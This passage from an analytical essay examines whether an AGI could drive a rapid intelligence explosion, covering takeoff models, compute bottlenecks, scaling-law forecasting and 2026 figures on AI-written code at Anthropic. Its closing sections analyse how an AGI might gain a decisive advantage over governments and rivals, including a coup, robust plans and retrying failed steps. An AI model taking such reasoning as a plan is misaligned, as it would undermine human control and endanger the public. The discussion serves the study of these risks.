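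The AGI would then need at least one more round to test whether the parts worked together. Success at binding is also weak evidence that a protein can move or build something, and nobody knows the success rate for machines of that kind. Simulation and parallel tests could reduce a hundred rounds to a handful, but the scenario's schedule allows only one.

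## What the limits imply for the growth of AI capability

Unlike tests of proteins or medicines, most experiments in AI research are computations. To find out whether a new training method works, a researcher trains one neural network with it and one without, then compares their scores. These experiments have no sim-to-real gap, because the trained network is itself the product. An AGI could therefore improve the programs it runs on even if it couldn't simulate the weather, a patient's liver or an election.

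An AGI doing AI research would still have to wait for experimental results. If a training run takes three months, repeating it exactly on the same chips also takes three months. But how long it waits depends on the supply of chips, not on how fast cells grow or metals wear out.

### Acceleration or fizzle

In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, the researcher Tom Davidson gave an example of how AI research could speed itself up. One AGI writes three research papers in three months. The ideas in them double the efficiency of its program, so two copies can now run on the same chips. Further ideas are harder to find. In another three months the two copies can write six papers, twice as many as the first doubling took, so progress speeds up if the next doubling takes fewer than six and slows down if it takes more. Four papers would take them two months, and eight would take four months.

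Davidson cited Epoch AI's finding that each doubling in the efficiency of image-recognition programs took slightly less than twice the effort of the one before. That is just enough for progress to accelerate, but he warned that the data were noisy and might not apply to AGI.

If every doubling took two-thirds as long as the previous one, the doublings would take 3 months, 2 months, 1.3 months and so on. Even an endless series of them would last only nine months, after which the number of AGIs would be infinite. Economists often describe such growth with the equation

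dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is the AI's capability or efficiency, k sets the pace, and r measures how strongly A speeds up its own growth. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date. In the nine-month example, r is about 1.6.

### Generation time

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity, as the philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If A grows at the rate A log A and starts at 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time, 20 million after two and 10²⁰ after three, but it is always finite. Ord thinks such growth is possible if, for example, each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's discoveries.

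Ord's main objection to predictions of infinite growth is that the equations treat improvement as continuous, when one AI has to exist before it can build the next. He calls the time for one such cycle the generation time. If the generation time is always a month, only twelve cycles fit into a year. Each could multiply capability by an enormous factor, but capability would still be finite at the end of the year.

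Infinite growth by a fixed date therefore requires the generation time to shrink toward zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. Each doubling of speed halves the time to the next, so the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole series ends after four years. But if the generations lasted a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total would grow without limit, and A would never reach infinity.

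Ord thinks it very unlikely that any real loop could shrink this far. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the ordinary program that feeds it tasks and tools, within seconds. Improving a model's main training takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's chips could take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so their gains would probably run out soon if nothing else improved. He expects growth to speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a faster exponential when the generation time stops falling, and then level off. He adds that even a steady tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, because it would bring a decade of progress every year.

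A fast takeoff is possible without infinite growth, but only if generations are short. If the rise from AGI to superintelligence took ten generations and had to fit into two weeks, each generation could last only 34 hours on average. That is enough time to rewrite a scaffold or give an existing model some extra training, but not to complete a three-month training run or make a new chip that takes 14 weeks to produce.

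Davidson points out that better software can shorten the training run. Suppose researchers have made training 10,000 times more efficient. Training for one month instead of three would use a third of the computation but still keep a gain of about 3,300 times. By the same arithmetic, a one-day run would keep a gain of about 110 times. However, the AGI would first have to find those improvements, which takes experiments.

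### Whether more researchers can replace more chips

An AGI could supply a huge number of AI researchers almost at once, while the number of chips for their experiments would grow much more slowly. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution (σ).

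Suppose researchers and computing power are equally important at first, and the number of researchers then rises a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. Under a standard economic formula, research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, research effort doesn't quite double, and even an infinite number of researchers could only double it.

Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

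But the companies' best models had also grown, so a realistic experiment needed more computation. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of nearly full-size experiments a company could run, instead of its total computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

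With a σ of 2.58, software research alone could produce an intelligence explosion as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly, but with a σ near zero, it could do so only if progress made further ideas easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

Neither estimate is reliable. They rest on 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing power each company used for research. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed it was always a third of what the company used to train its main models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs 10 per cent. A wrong ratio would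 matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu accept that their second estimate could be badly wrong if it had changed.

### Predicting large training runs from small ones

A company can run many more experiments if small training runs can simulate large ones. If a run with a thousandth of the usual computation gives a reliable answer, the company can test a thousand ideas with the computation that one full-size run would use.

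This often works because a language model's average error in predicting text falls in a regular way as training computation grows. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computation cuts the remaining error that training can remove by 20 per cent. Runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation would then leave errors of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64. If the pattern continues, a run with a million units will leave an error of 0.26. The three small runs together use about a nine-thousandth of the large run's computation. Davidson notes that OpenAI predicted the performance of one of its GPT models from experiments with 10,000 times less computation.

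This approach can fail when researchers compare two training methods. Suppose a rival method starts with an error of 1.20, but its error falls by 25 per cent with each tenfold increase. With 100 units its error is 0.68, so it still looks worse than the first method, but with a million units its error is 0.21, which is clearly better. Researchers who measured both trends precisely would notice this, but noise in small runs could easily hide the difference.

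Real improvements seem to behave this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for basic training 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements may therefore not show up in small experiments, and a better algorithm may be of little use until the company has more chips. Companies have published few such trends for training by trial and error, which has become an important part of making AI models.

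A good forecast of a model's average error also doesn't show what the model will be able to do. Davidson says it is hard to predict which dangerous abilities will emerge from training a model to predict the next word. An AGI could use small runs to choose a promising training method but still need the full run to find out what the resulting model can do.

It could also make do with fewer and shorter experiments by checking the code for subtle bugs beforehand, stopping each run as soon as the answer was clear, and studying old results more carefully. Davidson thinks the need for expensive experiments is the strongest objection to a rapid software takeoff, but not a decisive one, because millions of AGIs would be looking for ways around it.

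### What companies measured in 2026

Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's new code by May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's figure that each engineer added about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The amount of code Claude writes overstates the gain in research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, because the slowest remaining step now limits the overall speed.

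In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. A month later it reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Such judgements are uncertain. METR, which measures AI capabilities, assessed Anthropic's February risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and warned that staff surveys about AI's benefits are hard to calibrate. It also points out that research could speed up substantially before AI has automated all of it.

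Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They estimate that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both tripled each year in recent years, so effort had to double each time efficiency doubled to keep up the pace. Doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. For better AI to supply the extra effort by itself, each additional point on the index must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

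The observed gain in productivity is lower than 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high. If productivity only doubled, the gain was about 4 per cent per point.

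These averages don't show the upward trend. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 an Anthropic model made better research decisions than people in 64 per cent of comparisons, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note about the research (METR, 2026), two of the economists call the calculation a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

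The start of such an acceleration might also be hard to see. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. The number can pass 1 before progress looks unusually fast, just as an epidemic can begin with few cases. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips.

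Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about the loop's strength. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5 per cent of research in other fields, and the extra economic output pays for more research. Ord's argument about generation time is a reason to doubt that growth would become infinite, but it could still accelerate for a long time before any limit took effect.

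None of these measurements points to a takeoff within weeks. In 2023, Davidson described a very frightening scenario in which software progress was ten times faster than usual and made training about 10,000 times more efficient in a year. Two weeks at that average pace would make training only about 40 per cent more efficient. To fit the whole 10,000-fold gain into two weeks, software progress would have to be about 260 times its 2023 pace. The evidence doesn't prove this impossible, but a company that has not yet doubled its speed is far from it.

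### What better software would not supply

An intelligence explosion would eventually stop, and Ord lists several ceilings it might reach. The best possible silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chips it runs on. Training data lack many facts that people know but have never written down. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn new facts, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents. An AGI that had improved its software as far as possible would therefore still face the limits on simulation.

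It might also have improved much more at some tasks than at others. A computer can check whether a program runs faster or a mathematical proof is valid, so an AI can learn to write faster programs and valid proofs from millions of attempts. Ord notes that much recent progress came from training with such checks, and that performance may level off on tasks without them, even with unlimited computing power.

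Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. AI could improve rapidly at AI research but slowly at running a hospital. A narrow improvement might still lead to broad ones, for instance if an AI invented a way to learn from far fewer examples.

An AI could use simulations of the outside world for training. An accurate simulator of a chemical plant, for example, could grade millions of attempts to run the plant, much as a computer grades a program. Without such a simulator, or a good substitute, the AI would have to learn from real plants, only as fast as they operate. The limits on simulation could therefore leave an AGI superhuman at writing software but much less capable at tasks that nobody can simulate or check.

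### Advantage without accurate forecasts

Even without accurate simulations, an AI or the people who controlled it might gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival could stop them. Davidson gives the example of a company that could use its superintelligence to carry out a coup in a large country.

Rapid software progress could turn a small lead into a large one. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a company three months ahead of its rival has algorithms about 1.3 times as efficient. If progress were ten times faster, the same three-month lead would make them about 16 times as efficient, so the leader could run far more copies of its AI on the same number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in power.

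Someone with a better AI could also win most contests without reliably predicting the outcome of any one of them. If an AGI had a 60 per cent chance of winning each of 101 independent contests, such as bids for contracts, it would have about a 98 per cent chance of winning more than half.

Correcting mistakes further reduces the need for forecasts. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success. The chance that they all succeed at the first attempt is 12 per cent. If the AGI can see which steps have failed and retry each of them once, the plan's chance of success rises to 82 per cent.

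An AGI can also choose a plan that works in many circumstances. Suppose a government might respond to the AGI in three equally likely ways. One plan has a 95 per cent chance of success against one response but only 10 per cent against each of the others, so its overall chance is 38 per cent. A plan with a 70 per cent chance against all three is better, and it doesn't require predicting the government's response. The first plan is better only if the AGI is more than about 71 per cent sure that the government will respond in the way that plan suits.

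These methods are less useful for long plans that depend on people and institutions. If a plan had 20 successive steps that each took a month, it would take at least 20 months, however fast the AGI thought. The AGI also can't try again if its first failure alerts opponents or can't be undone, as with a failed coup. A plan that accounts for every response the AGI has thought of may still fail if a government does something else.

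People are already slowing the growth of AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. An AGI might persuade some opponents or build elsewhere, but permits and construction would still take time. Meanwhile, rivals could improve their own AI, copy the AGI's methods or cut off its power supply.

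The case that an AGI could gain a decisive advantage without accurate simulation is therefore strongest where the AGI can collect many small gains and survive its failures, as in business or research, and weakest for a single secret plan that must succeed the first time. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which people remain in charge and companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Such a company could outcompete its rivals without predicting the world much better than they do.

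The limits affect four kinds of progress differently.

| What an AGI might want | What limits it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Longer forecasts | Imprecise data, chaos, and people who react to forecasts or hide their plans | Estimates of probabilities, and slightly longer forecasts from better measurements |
| Earlier physical technologies | Tests that take a fixed time, and the time to build things | Fewer tests, more of them in parallel, and faster equipment |
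| Faster software progress | Chips for experiments, training time, and ideas that become harder to find | Large speed-ups without any simulation of the outside world |
| An advantage over rivals | Rivals with similar AI, slow institutions, and failures that can't be undone | A large and growing lead, even with poor forecasts |
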